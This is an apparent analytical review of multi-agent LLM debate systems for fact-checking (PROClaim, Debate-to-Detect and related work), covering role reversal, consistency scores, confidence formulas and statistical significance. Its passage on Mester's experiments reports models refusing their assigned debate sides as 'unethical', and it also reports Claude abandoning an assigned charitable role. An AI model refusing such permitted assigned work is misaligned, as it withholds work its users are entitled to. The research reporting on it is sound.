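PROClaim measures argument consistency. After the second debate, another model reads what each advocate argued on both sides. It checks whether the later arguments contradict the earlier ones and whether the advocate used the evidence consistently or opportunistically, then gives a score from 0 to 10.

In the heart case, GPT-5 mini received 9 and DeepSeek-V3.2 received 8, for an overall score of 8.5. The scorer found no direct contradictions. It noted that the advocates had used the same autopsy studies to argue both sides, calling the findings "heterogeneous and non-specific" when supporting the claim and "direct tissue-level corroboration" when opposing it, but it treated these descriptions as differences in emphasis.

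That score of 9 looks generous. Arguing for the claim, GPT-5 mini said that raised biomarkers were signs of critical illness, not definitive evidence of heart muscle damage, and that the autopsies showed no consistent pattern of cell death. Arguing against it, the same model called the biomarker troponin "a direct marker of cardiomyocyte damage" (damage to heart muscle cells) and the autopsies incontrovertible proof. An advocate could reconcile some of this by arguing that troponin shows damage but not that the virus caused it. But the two speeches still conflict on what the troponin test demonstrates.

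The scorer is DeepSeek-R1 in the paper's list of model assignments but DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the two advocates, in the published case. If the case is accurate, DeepSeek-V3.2 graded its own arguments, which is a further problem. It gave itself the lower score, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but it may have overlooked contradictions in its own style of argument.

Chowdhury and colleagues read the high score as a good sign. They reason that a capable advocate should argue comparably well from either side, just as a lawyer who understands the evidence should be able to argue the opposing brief. They conclude that the models were not repeating their first position out of habit, and that the research on heart injury supports more than one framing. The final verdict then depends more on how the panel weighs the whole case than on the advocates.

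Part of this conclusion follows from the experiment's design. The program clears the debate's history before the reversal, so an advocate enters the second debate with no record of its first position. It can carry over only whatever opinion its training gave it. A harder test of anchoring would leave the earlier arguments in view and see whether the model could still argue the other side.

The paper also draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same case. When comparing PROClaim with single models such as GPT-5 mini, it cites the reversal as evidence that these models can argue plausibly for opposite conclusions depending on how a prompt frames the task. It treats this as a weakness, because the models are swayed by the assigned position when they should reason from the evidence. Both readings fit the transcripts, since an advocate that argues well for both sides may be representing a real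 dispute or may be skilled at making any evidence fit its instructions.

On either reading, a high score is no reason to trust the verdict. If the evidence supports both sides, the verdict deserves less confidence. If the advocates can make any evidence fit, the score reflects their skill and is little help in judging the claim. The heart claim was labeled false, but its score would still have been 8.5 if the panel had voted the other way.

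A low score is just as hard to interpret, because strong evidence can make a model abandon its side. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) studied TRUST, which rates political statements using a critical, a balanced and a charitable advocate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the charitable advocate on 30 English statements, five times each. It received a fact-check report and instructions to look for a valid core in the statement even if the report contradicted it. Mistral Large then classified the position each text actually took.

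Claude also rated the factual quality of each statement. The texts kept to the charitable role in all 44 cases with a positive rating, 18 of 35 with a neutral rating and none of the 71 with a negative rating. The rating and the text came from the same run, so they may partly reflect a single judgment. Still, the instruction to be charitable had no visible effect when Claude rated a statement negatively. Mistral Large kept to the role more often than Claude, in 67% of texts against 39%, though Mistral Large was classifying its own writing.

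Suppose an advocate in PROClaim behaved this way, arguing against a false claim in the first debate and then, when told to argue for it, continuing to point out that it was false. Its arguments would be consistent with each other, but it would not have fully taken up the opposing position, and Chowdhury and colleagues use the score to measure both. A low score could then mean that the evidence was too one-sided to argue against, which is a reason for more confidence in the verdict.

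This may be uncommon in PROClaim, whose prompts require partisan argument. Its advocates used explicit phrases of concession, such as "I concede", at most 0.03 times per 1,000 words. That count would miss weak arguments made without an explicit concession. The average consistency scores suggest there were some, since the Defense scored only 6.22, compared with 7.80 for the Plaintiff, and tended to carry over reasoning from its previous role.

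### How the score changes the stated confidence

The consistency score reaches the final result in two ways. The judges see a summary of the reversal before voting, so it can influence the verdict. After the vote, the score also changes the confidence that PROClaim attaches to it:

confidence = 0.8 × (winning votes / 3) + 0.3 × q + r + s

Here q is the average of the judges' scores for evidence, argument and reliability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The term r adjusts for consistency. It is +0.10 for a score of 7 or more, 0 for a score from 5 up to but not including 7, and −0.05 for anything lower. The term s comes from the winning advocate's self-assessment. The system sets any result above 1 to 1 and any result below 0 to 0.

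The table shows the effect of r when judge quality is 0.7, before adding the self-assessment. A 2–1 vote gives a total of 0.743, with 0.533 from the votes and 0.21 from judge quality. A unanimous vote gives a total of 1.01.

| Consistency score | 2–1 verdict | Unanimous verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.843 | 1.00 |
| 5 up to 7 | 0.743 | 1.00 |
| Below 5 | 0.693 | 0.96 |

Consistency therefore matters mainly when the panel is divided. A unanimous verdict starts so close to the maximum that a good score adds almost nothing and a bad one removes little. This is a drawback because a unanimous panel may share a bias. The cutoffs also make small scoring differences important. The two advocates' average scores, 7.80 and 6.22, have a mean of 7.01, almost exactly where the adjustment jumps from 0 to +0.10.

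Chowdhury and colleagues made the reward larger than the penalty because models struggle to keep up a persona over long debates. They expect some drift and treat high consistency as a marker of reliability. This is a reasonable argument about an advocate's reliability, but it doesn't establish that the panel is more likely to be right, which is what the confidence figure is supposed to express.

For the heart claim, PROClaim reported a confidence of 0.902 despite the 2–1 vote. The votes contributed 0.533, and the judges' scores for evidence and argument added about 0.143. The published case does not give the judges' reliability scores, which could add at most 0.10, so the panel's total contribution was between 0.677 and 0.777. The consistency score of 8.5 added 0.10, and the remaining 0.025 to 0.125 must have come from the winning advocate's self-assessment. With the same votes and a consistency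 score below 5, the confidence would have been 0.752.

This result conflicts with the paper's claim that very high confidence requires a unanimous panel. The votes and the judges' scores alone give a 2–1 verdict a confidence of at most 0.833, but the adjustments can raise it much further. The self-assessment term, 0.6 × (grade − 0.5) with a floor of −0.15, can add up to 0.30. With judge quality at 0.7 and high consistency, a divided panel's verdict reaches a confidence of 1.00 if the winning advocate grades itself about 0.76. In the second round on the heart claim, GPT-5 mini gave itself 0.73 for arguing the losing side.

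## What PROClaim's measurements show about the second debate

Chowdhury and colleagues tested PROClaim on 120 of the 1,504 claims that Wang and colleagues collected for Check-COVID. To see what each component contributes, they removed one at a time and ran the same claims again. The full system gave the right verdict on 98 claims, and the version without the role reversal on 93.

| System | Correct | Accuracy | Kappa | Rounds | Documents | Tokens |
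|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PROClaim | 98 | 81.7% | 0.468 | 5.47 | 67.5 | 210,900 |
| Without role reversal | 93 | 77.5% | 0.513 | 2.88 | 54.0 | 147,300 |
| Without progressive retrieval | 89 | 74.2% | 0.599 | 6.00 | 37.5 | 188,900 |
| Without self-assessment | 97 | 80.8% | 0.591 | 7.06 | 81.5 | 247,300 |
| One judge instead of three | 94 | 78.3% | – | 5.29 | 68.8 | 195,900 |
| Standard debate | 86 | 71.7% | – | 2.00 | 12.1 | 18,900 |
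| One call to GPT-5 mini | 103 | 85.8% | – | – | 19.3 | – |
| One call to DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 80.0% | – | – | 18.5 | – |

Rounds, documents and tokens are averages per claim, and the round count includes both debates when there are two. Kappa measures how much the judges agree. Progressive retrieval is the searching advocates do during a debate. The standard debate has two advocates, one judge and none of PROClaim's additions. The single calls also receive retrieved documents.

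### Five claims out of 120

An improvement of five claims could easily be chance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests of language models and found that the usual formula makes error bars too narrow. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend, gives an accuracy range of about 74% to 88% for the full system and 69% to 84% for the version without the reversal.

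Those ranges overlap heavily, but they ignore the fact that both versions judged the same claims. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends comparing systems item by item, because this cancels variation that comes from some items being harder than others. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, do this with the exact McNemar test. It ignores every claim on which two systems were both right or both wrong, and asks how often a fair coin would divide the remaining claims as unevenly as the systems did. (Their own system is also called ProClaim, but it is unrelated. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the courtroom system, and its paper has had no revision since March 2026.)

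At best, the reversal corrected the verdicts on five claims and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split that one-sided would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the reversal corrected ten verdicts and spoiled five, the probability would be 0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues don't report the split, but no split with a net gain of five would meet that threshold. If the true pattern is ten to five, an experiment would need about 560 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

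The full system's results varied between runs by much more than five claims. Its accuracy was 95.0% in the first run, 81.7% in the second and 79.0% in the third. The headline figure of 81.7% comes from taking the majority verdict of the three runs on each claim, and happens to equal the second run's accuracy. The version without role reversal scored only 1.5 points below the full system's worst run.

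Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to chance in the sequence of exchanges between agents, but their totals make this hard to accept. The first run got 114 claims right, but only 98 were right in at least two runs, so at least 16 claims were right in the first run and wrong in both of the others. The paper also reports an "oracle" accuracy of 95.8%, or 115 claims, presumably those that at least one run got right. That leaves 17 claims that only one run got right, at least 16 of them in the first run. If the runs differed only by chance, each run would be equally likely to be the one that got such a claim right, and a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a million times. Something probably changed for the whole batch after the first run, such as a setting or the model version a provider was serving. A difference of five claims therefore means very little unless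 the version without the reversal ran under the same conditions as the runs it is compared with.

The third run also shows a kind of error that the reversal cannot remove. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the step that splits claims into premises led the searches towards one-sided evidence, and the system then failed to refute many claims it should have refuted. The judges agreed with one another about as much as usual. Like the other two runs, this one included the reversal, but both debates use the same premises and begin with the same exhibits, so a bias introduced at that stage remains whichever model argues for the claim.

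### What else the second debate adds

Even if the gain is real, the role reversal may not have caused it, because the second debate also changes other things. The average number of rounds rises from 2.88 to 5.47, the evidence pool grows from 54.0 to 67.5 documents, and the number of tokens per claim increases by 43%. The judges also read a summary of the reversal.

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra searching. They report that the evidence pool shrinks by 20% without the reversal, and conclude that the second pass finds evidence the first one missed and is more than "a mere consistency check". If they are right, a second debate in which the models kept their original roles might have done just as well.

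The experiment doesn't compare the reversed debate with a second debate in which the models keep their original roles. For that comparison, PROClaim would clear the history and restore the original exhibits as it does now, but GPT-5 mini would again argue for the claim and DeepSeek-V3.2 against it, for as many rounds as the reversed debate lasts. The judges would read a summary of this repeated debate in the same place in their prompt. If the repeated debate also raised the score to 98, swapping the roles would have had no detectable effect. If the score stayed at 93, the swap would be the likely cause of the increase, though so small a sample would leave some uncertainty. A further version could hold the documents constant, as *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) does when it varies which model fills each role.

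Controls of this kind can show that a second look accounts for most of an effect that seems to come from debate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasoning. On the 291 pieces for which every judge gave a readable answer in every round, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. When Shu instead asked the judges to look again without showing them anything from their peers, 79.6% of the rise still occurred. The experiment measured agreement on code, so its results don't establish how much a repeated debate would help PROClaim.

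The number of documents does not fully explain the results either. Without self-assessment, PROClaim gathered an average of 81.5 documents over 7.06 rounds, more of both than the full system, but got one fewer claim right. GPT-5 mini did best of all with an average of 19.3 documents. Extra searching may help only when it finds a particular document that the first debate lacked, and the average number of documents does not measure how often that happened. For each claim that only the full system got right, a reader could check the saved debate records to see whether the judges relied on a document that first appeared in the second debate.

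The experiment on progressive retrieval has a similar weakness. Removing progressive retrieval lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, or nine claims, the largest drop from removing any single component. But that version also lacked the rules that end a debate early, and it limited each debate to three rounds instead of the full system's ten. Chowdhury and colleagues say that its debates ran longer because the evidence was weaker. The average they report is 6.00 rounds, exactly the total for two three-round debates, so the debates apparently ran to their limit.

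### Agreement among the judges and the "inconclusive" votes

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two judges agree on 80% of claims and each rejects half of them. Two judges deciding independently at those rates would agree 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. If each judge instead rejects 80% of claims, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.375. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so judges who all make the same mistake raise kappa as much as judges who are all right.

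When Chowdhury and colleagues removed progressive retrieval, agreement between the judges (kappa) rose from 0.468 to 0.599 while accuracy fell. They call this an "epistemic bubble", in which judges with less evidence converge on wrong verdicts. This is plausible, since judges with fewer documents have fewer reasons to differ. But removing self-assessment raised kappa almost as much, to 0.591, and reduced the number of correct verdicts by only one. Kappa was 0.429 in the most accurate of the three full runs, 0.549 in the second most accurate and 0.474 in the least accurate. In these data, high agreement is not a reliable sign of either accurate or inaccurate verdicts.

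*JuryProbe* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It gave panels of models false scientific claims to judge without reference documents. One panel accepted 44 of 190 false claims, 21 of them unanimously, so agreement among the models would have hidden those errors. Checking every accepted claim against the full abstract of a relevant paper reduced the false acceptances from 44 to two.

Adding the reversal to PROClaim lowered kappa from 0.513 to 0.468. The second debate may have given the judges better reasons to disagree, or it may only have made some of them less certain. The difference matters because an "inconclusive" verdict counts as "supported". A panel that moves from "not supported" to "inconclusive" therefore corrects an error if the claim is true, even though no judge has come to believe it, and makes an error if the claim is false. Chowdhury and colleagues report that all three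 judges answer "not supported" or "inconclusive" too often, so the rule offsets a known bias. Some of the five extra claims could have come from the judges hesitating more.

PROClaim's rule of counting "inconclusive" as a vote for the claim may account for a large part of the system's accuracy. In the first run, the panel's verdicts matched the labels on 95.0% of claims, yet the kappa between each judge and the labels was only 0.41 to 0.44. The kappa calculation counts "inconclusive" as a disagreement with the label. For example, a hypothetical judge might be given 60 true claims and 60 false ones. It rejects 57 of the false claims and accepts three. It accepts 18 of the true claims, rejects three and calls 39 inconclusive. Only 62.5% of its answers match the labels, and its kappa is 0.43, but under PROClaim's rule it scores 95.0%.

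The real judges may have behaved differently from this one, but frequent "inconclusive" votes are the simplest way to reconcile the two sets of figures. Counting the inconclusive verdicts with and without the role reversal would show whether the second debate helped the panel decide or made it abstain more often.

### One call to GPT-5 mini

PROClaim got 12 more claims right than the standard debate, but the two differ in almost everything, including documents, rounds and judges, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reversal contributed. PROClaim also got five more claims right than a version of itself without the reversal. But GPT-5 mini, answering once with about 19 retrieved documents, got 103 right, which is five more than PROClaim. Treating the first five-claim difference as evidence that the reversal works would mean also treating the second as evidence that the whole courtroom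 procedure makes GPT-5 mini's answers worse. Neither difference is large enough to be conclusive on 120 claims.

Part of the reason may be the roles PROClaim gives its models. GPT-5 mini has no vote, so its assessment of the claim affects the verdict only through speeches it is instructed to slant. The accuracy of the three judges when they answer alone would show whether the panel or the debate is limiting the system's accuracy.

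Chowdhury and colleagues reply first that the oracle accuracy of 95.8% shows higher potential than GPT-5 mini's 85.8%. But this compares the best of three attempts with a single attempt. Picking the right attempt requires knowing the answer, and the oracle accuracy of three calls to GPT-5 mini would also be at least as high as the accuracy of any one of them.

The PROClaim paper's second, stronger reply is that its debates leave a record of the admitted documents and their weights, each side's arguments, the critic's comments and each judge's opinion, while a single call returns a verdict from one pass over the evidence. The paper calls this "deliberative traceability" and argues that reviewers in medicine, finance or law may need it even if it makes verdicts somewhat less accurate. For the heart claim, a reviewer can see from the transcripts that GPT-5 mini described the same autopsy studies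 in opposite ways, and can then read the studies. But the record for that claim involved 124 documents, 40 searches and 441,109 tokens, about twice the average number of tokens. It would take an experiment with reviewers to find out whether they catch more errors with such a record than with a short explanation and its sources.

The paper also presents PROClaim as an efficient use of tokens, since no version with one component removed uses fewer tokens and is at least as accurate. That comparison includes only the debate systems. A single call to GPT-5 mini, with fewer than a third of the documents and no debate, would offer a much better trade-off between accuracy and token use than those systems do.

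### Do the confidence figures predict correct verdicts?

A system that needs a lot of computation could still be useful if it reliably identified which of its verdicts to trust. Chowdhury and colleagues test this with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. PROClaim's error is 0.034, which would be very good.

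The calculation covers 118 predictions, however, of which 113 were correct. This accuracy of 95.76% is close to the first run's and far above the 81.7% that the paper reports for the system. The average confidence of these predictions was about 0.94. With the same confidence and an accuracy of 81.7%, the calibration error would be at least 0.12, because it cannot be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. Only eight predictions had a confidence below 0.8, and seven of them were correct.

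The unusually accurate sample also influenced the confidence formula. Chowdhury and colleagues chose 0.8 as the coefficient on the judges' votes after trying several values, and report that 0.6 gave a calibration error of 0.180. They say that using 0.8 instead of 0.6 reduced overconfidence. But when 95.76% of predictions are correct, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.042 to the error, so most of the 0.180 must have been underconfidence. Average confidence at 0.6 was therefore between 0.78 and 0.86, a range that includes the system's reported accuracy of 81.7%. The search probably made the confidence figures too high for the system's usual performance.

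The 0.180 appears again in the paper's argument against single calls, as an example of how poorly they express confidence. But it comes from PROClaim with the rejected coefficient, so it isn't evidence about single calls.

A separate set of figures is meant to show that the reversal breaks up early consensus. These use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, use it to decide when a debate among judges has settled. For each possible value x, a cumulative distribution F(x) gives the share of cases at or below x, and the statistic is the largest gap between two such curves:

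D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

D must lie between 0 and 1 because both curves run from 0 to 1. Chowdhury and colleagues report averages of 1.13 to 1.14 for the first round and values as low as −0.013 for the eighth, so they calculated something other than D.

In PROClaim's figures, the value is about 0.02 in the second round, jumps to between 0.33 and 0.59 in the third, and then mostly declines. PROClaim interprets the jump as the moment when the advocates change sides and disrupt a premature consensus. But first debates average 2.88 rounds, so for many claims the third round is still part of the first debate. PROClaim also concedes that the calculation uses final confidence scores rather than measurements from each round, and final scores can't show what changed between rounds. Even a valid jump at the start of the second debate might not be due to the change of sides, because clearing the history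 and starting again could produce one even if the advocates kept their sides.

Chowdhury and colleagues propose one more warning sign, which is that the advocates' grades for their own arguments fluctuate more in debates that end in a wrong verdict. They call this a "Logic Lie Detector", but their evidence is mainly plots of about ten debates for each way of ending. To use it as a detector, an operator would need a threshold and would need to know what share of wrong verdicts it catches and what share of correct ones it flags by mistake.

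Argument consistency, the score that comes from the reversal itself, has the least support as a sign of a reliable verdict. The paper reports average scores, but not how accuracy varies with them. The scorer was also one of the advocates, DeepSeek-V3.2, according to both the paper's main table of roles and the published heart case. Justifying the confidence bonus for a high score would require showing that, among verdicts with the same vote split, high-scoring ones are right more often than low-scoring ones. PROClaim already saves the data needed for that comparison, but 120 claims might be too few to settle it.

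## Other fact-checking debates that reverse roles, speaking order or labels

PROClaim swaps the two models but keeps the speaking order and courtroom titles the same. Han and colleagues tested the effects of speaking order and titles in Debate-to-Detect, where every agent is GPT-4o, so swapping models would change nothing. They used 100 fake and 100 real items from FakeNewsDataset, a public collection of news articles. Normally the supporting side opens, and the prompts call the two sides "Affirmative" and "Negative". The researchers had the refuting side open in one experiment and changed the sides' titles in another.

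### A score out of 35

The judges in Debate-to-Detect divide 35 points between the two sides, so a tie is impossible. An item counts as real if the supporting side gets 18 points or more.

Han and colleagues measured the absolute difference in score, Δ, after each change. They treated a Δ of 5 or less as strong consistency and one above 5 and up to 10 as moderate variation. They also recorded whether the verdict stayed the same, which Δ does not measure. If the supporting side drops from 19 points to 16, Δ is 3, but the verdict changes from real to fake.

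| Change | Items | Same verdict, Δ up to 5 | Same verdict, Δ above 5 and up to 10 | Different verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuting side opens | 100 fake | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| Refuting side opens | 100 real | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| New titles | 100 fake | 94 | 1 | 5 |
| New titles | 100 real | 96 | 0 | 4 |

The verdict changed for 12 of the 200 items (6%) when the order changed, and for 9 (4.5%) when the titles changed. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 3.5% to 10.2% and 2.4% to 8.3%, so the experiment can't show that order matters more than titles.

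No score moved by more than 10 points, which is fairly good evidence against a large order effect. In the additive model, reversing only the order changes the sign of o, which moves the score by 35 × |o| points on this scale. The order effect of 0.4 in the made-up liquor example would have moved it by 14 points. A Δ of 5 corresponds to an order effect of about 0.14.

In all 21 cases where the verdict changed, Δ was 5 or less, so the original scores must have been close, with the supporting side between 13 and 22 points. The liquor debate, which ended 10 to 25, was outside that range. Han and colleagues don't report how many of the 200 items were inside it, so the share of close verdicts that would change is unknown.

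A smaller order effect is still possible. Han and colleagues did not compare their 6% with the rate for debates rerun unchanged. If unchanged debates also change verdict 6% of the time, speaking order may have had no effect. Δ also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether opening tended to help a side. If all 12 changed verdicts favoured the opening side, accuracy would be six points higher when the correct side opened than when it spoke second. If six favoured each side, accuracy would be the same in either order.

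Neither experiment changed the judges, although Debate-to-Detect depends on them more than on any stage of the argument. Han and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with another model at one stage at a time and measured the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases. Replacing it at the judging stage produced both the largest drop, 6.87 points with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the largest gain, 3.03 points with the stronger GPT-4.1.

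### What the label test can detect

Han and colleagues changed the debaters' titles to "Supporter" and "Skeptic" in every prompt and kept the model and the speaking order the same. This experiment tests for a persona effect that PROClaim's reversal cannot detect. If judges trust an "Affirmative" more than a "Negative", or a "Plaintiff" more than a "Defense", the title gives its side an advantage whichever model argues that side.

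Earlier work had given some reason to suspect such an effect. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of debates. It found that the wording of labels affected their judgments (a lexical bias) and that they consistently favoured the second candidate.

But replacing titles is a weaker test than reversing them, because it measures only the difference between the old titles' effect, p, and the new titles' effect, p′. "Supporter" might help its side as much as "Affirmative" does, and then the score would not move however large the advantage was. "Skeptic" is not obviously neutral either, since a fact-checker is supposed to be sceptical. A full reversal would need titles that fit either side, such as "Team Blue" and "Team Green". Swapping those between two debates would change the sign of the label effect,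 which is impossible with titles that describe the positions themselves.

A persona also includes more than a title. Debate-to-Detect gives its agents professional profiles suited to the topic, such as a public health expert with more than 15 years of experience. When Han and colleagues gave every agent a generic profile, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.4% on Weibo21 and from 81.7% to 78.5% on FakeNewsDataset. The specific profiles apparently help, but both sides lost them at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more impressive profile gives one side an advantage. Giving the two sides unequal profiles and then swapping them would test that.

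### Speaking order on COVID and climate claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) provide evidence closer to PROClaim's material, because their COVID-19 claims also come from the Check-COVID dataset. They used GPT-4o and then manual review to select 121 claims that a non-expert could plausibly get wrong. Two GPT-4o debaters argued "true" and "false" for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round.

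Some judges were people and others were models. The model judges also assessed a second set of claims about climate change, from the Climate-FEVER dataset.

Among the model judges, whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Rahman and colleagues do not say in the text how large the difference was or which position helped, so their finding is evidence of an order effect in GPT-4o but cannot be used to estimate how often the order would change a verdict.

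GPT-4o and Qwen had similar overall accuracy on the COVID-19 debates, at 69.8% and 70.7%. A developer who compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer the judge that was less affected by speaking order.

The two experiments may not conflict, although Han and colleagues' results for GPT-4o look more reassuring. Rahman and colleagues used one judge, while Debate-to-Detect adds up the scores of five. Rahman and colleagues also chose difficult claims, which probably produce more close decisions. Debate-to-Detect's GPT-4o judges could have been sensitive to order as well, since its 12 changed verdicts are compatible with a six-point difference in accuracy.

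The order effect applies only to the debates. Rahman and colleagues compared these with a setting they call consultancy, in which a single GPT-4o adviser argues unopposed for an answer assigned at random. In the pooled results, human judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the correct answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Human judges who heard both sides were right 70.1% of the time. Reversing a lone adviser's position would thus reveal a very large effect, part of which a debate already removes by giving the judge both cases.

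Personas can affect the judge too. Rahman and colleagues gave some GPT-4o judges the background of a human participant, including age, political views and beliefs about vaccines and masks. When the debaters did not know the personas, these judges were right 77.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The personas helped here, but exchanging the advocates would not remove any bias a persona gave the judge about a claim.

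### Reversal as a way to reduce bias or compare models

Before PROClaim, at least two systems had debaters switch roles for other purposes. Chowdhury and colleagues cite Courtroom-FND, a fake-news detection system that Jin and colleagues published in 2025, as switching roles to mitigate bias. They also cite *Uncertainty-Aware Role-Switching Debate*, from the same year and by a different Liu and colleagues, as using the switch to elicit uncertainty.

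Averaging is the simplest way to reduce a bias with a reversal. Denise Mester, in *Arguing for the Truth?*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet debate 50 questions, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. Half were yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a dataset based on Wikipedia articles, and half were exam questions reduced to two possible answers. Each question had two debates, one with Gemini as Debater A and Claude as Debater B, and one with the models exchanged. Mester then averaged each model's results:

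win rate = ½ × (win rate as Debater A + win rate as Debater B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemini wins 65% of its debates against Claude as Debater A and 45% as Debater B, so Claude wins 55% as A and 35% as B. Being Debater A raises either model's win rate by 20 percentage points, but the averages across both roles, 55% for Gemini and 45% for Claude, show only the difference between the models.

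Gemini had the higher average win rate on both sets of questions, though each model's rate on each set came from only 50 debates. Averaging removes the advantage of position, which isolates the effect of the model. PROClaim instead needs a verdict that does not depend on which model argued which side. An experimenter can use the same pair of debates for either purpose by averaging the results for each model or for each claim.

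An average win rate also doesn't show what happened on individual questions. In six of the BoolQ debates, the judge answered "true" but declared the debater arguing for "false" the winner. Only one question produced this contradiction in both arrangements, while four others produced it in just one. Counting such differences between arrangements would have given some indication of the judge's reliability, and Mester already had the debates needed to do it.

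In several debates on mathematics and physics, both models abandoned the answers that Mester had assigned to them, and some objected that arguing for a wrong answer would be unethical. Averaging cannot correct for this, because exchanging the models balances the two sides only if each model argues for its assigned answer.

### Three uses of a reversal

A second debate can help cancel a bias, estimate uncertainty or check a verdict. Each use requires different things from the judge and the analysis.

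To cancel a bias, the results of the two debates have to be combined into one verdict. Suppose that in Debate-to-Detect the supporting side gets 20 points when it opens and 14 when it speaks second. The average is 17, just under half of the 35 points, so the combined verdict is "fake", although the first debate alone would have given "real". Averaging removes the effects that the reversal swaps between the sides, but keeps any bias that the reversal doesn't swap.

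This method works better with scores than with verdicts, because one "real" and one "fake" make a tie. Ties can be very common when the bias is strong. Carro and colleagues report that one group of Gemma judges was right 94.8% of the time when the correct side came first, and 29.3% when it came second. The verdict must therefore have changed with the order in at least 65.5% of the debates, and combining the two verdicts would have left those debates tied.

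To estimate uncertainty, a system would use the gap between the results instead of their average. Scores of 20 and 14 have the same average as scores of 18 and 16, but the wider gap in the first pair suggests that the outcome depends more on the conditions of the debate. Part of any gap is due to chance, so several runs in each arrangement would give a better estimate than one.

To convert a gap in points into a probability of error, a developer could also run the system on claims with known labels, group the verdicts by the size of the gap, and measure how often each group was wrong. Without that step, a small gap shows only that the result is stable under one particular swap, which doesn't justify stating high confidence.

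An audit keeps the original verdict and uses the second debate to decide whether a person should review it. The judges must rule on each debate separately, which PROClaim's panel does not do. The audit is useful if it flags a large share of the wrong verdicts and few of the correct ones, so the flip rate alone is not enough to evaluate it.

Debate-to-Detect's results show that such an audit can miss many errors. The system was 81.65% accurate on FakeNewsDataset, so about 37 of the 200 verdicts would have been wrong if the sample was typical. Reversing the speaking order changed only 12 verdicts, so an audit based on this reversal would have missed about 25 errors even if all 12 had originally been wrong. A reviewer could have found the same 12 without a second debate by checking every item on which the supporting side first scored between 13 and 22 points, but this would also have included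 an unknown number of other close verdicts.

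## Speaking order and personality in mirrored debates

In the order tests on news and health claims, every advocate kept its assigned side. When agents can change their answers, speaking order has a further effect because it determines who answers before hearing anyone else. Xu and colleagues measured this with mirrored debates, which use the same agents, questions and rules but a different speaking order.

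### Moving the strong agent from last to first

Each debate team had two copies of a weaker model and one copy of a stronger model. Xu and colleagues formed ten such teams from seven models, always with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash as the strong agent. The teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA test academic subjects, the last two at graduate level, and AQuA-RAT contains algebra problems. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything said so far. The majority answer in the last round became the team's answer.

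The strong agent spoke either first (strong, weak, weak) or last (weak, weak, strong) in every round. Since the agents take turns in a circle, the two schedules differ only in whether one strong turn comes at the start or the end of the debate. The other eleven turns come in the same order. Any difference in results must therefore come from whether the strong agent gives the opening or the closing answer.

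To measure influence, the researchers also asked each model every question alone. They then looked at the questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed and the debate had adopted one of their two answers:

strong agent's influence = disputes won by the strong model's answer / all such disputes

An influence of 60% means the strong model's original answer won 60% of these disputes and the weak model's won 40%. About 45% of the questions qualified. On the others, the models agreed from the start or the debate ended on a third answer.

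| Benchmark | Influence, strong first | Influence, strong last | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2% | 63.1% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.7% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Speaking first gave the strong agent more influence in all 40 combinations of team and benchmark. Accuracy was higher in 30 of these combinations when the strong agent spoke first, lower in eight and equal in two. When answering alone, the strong models scored an average of 21 points higher than the weak ones. With a gap ten points wider than that, the effect of speaking order on influence was about four points smaller.

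One SuperGPQA question shows how a strong agent can lose its influence. The question asks what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering alone, correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite spoke first and chose the thickness of the key. Gemini 2.5 Flash immediately agreed with them, so no agent ever proposed the correct answer.

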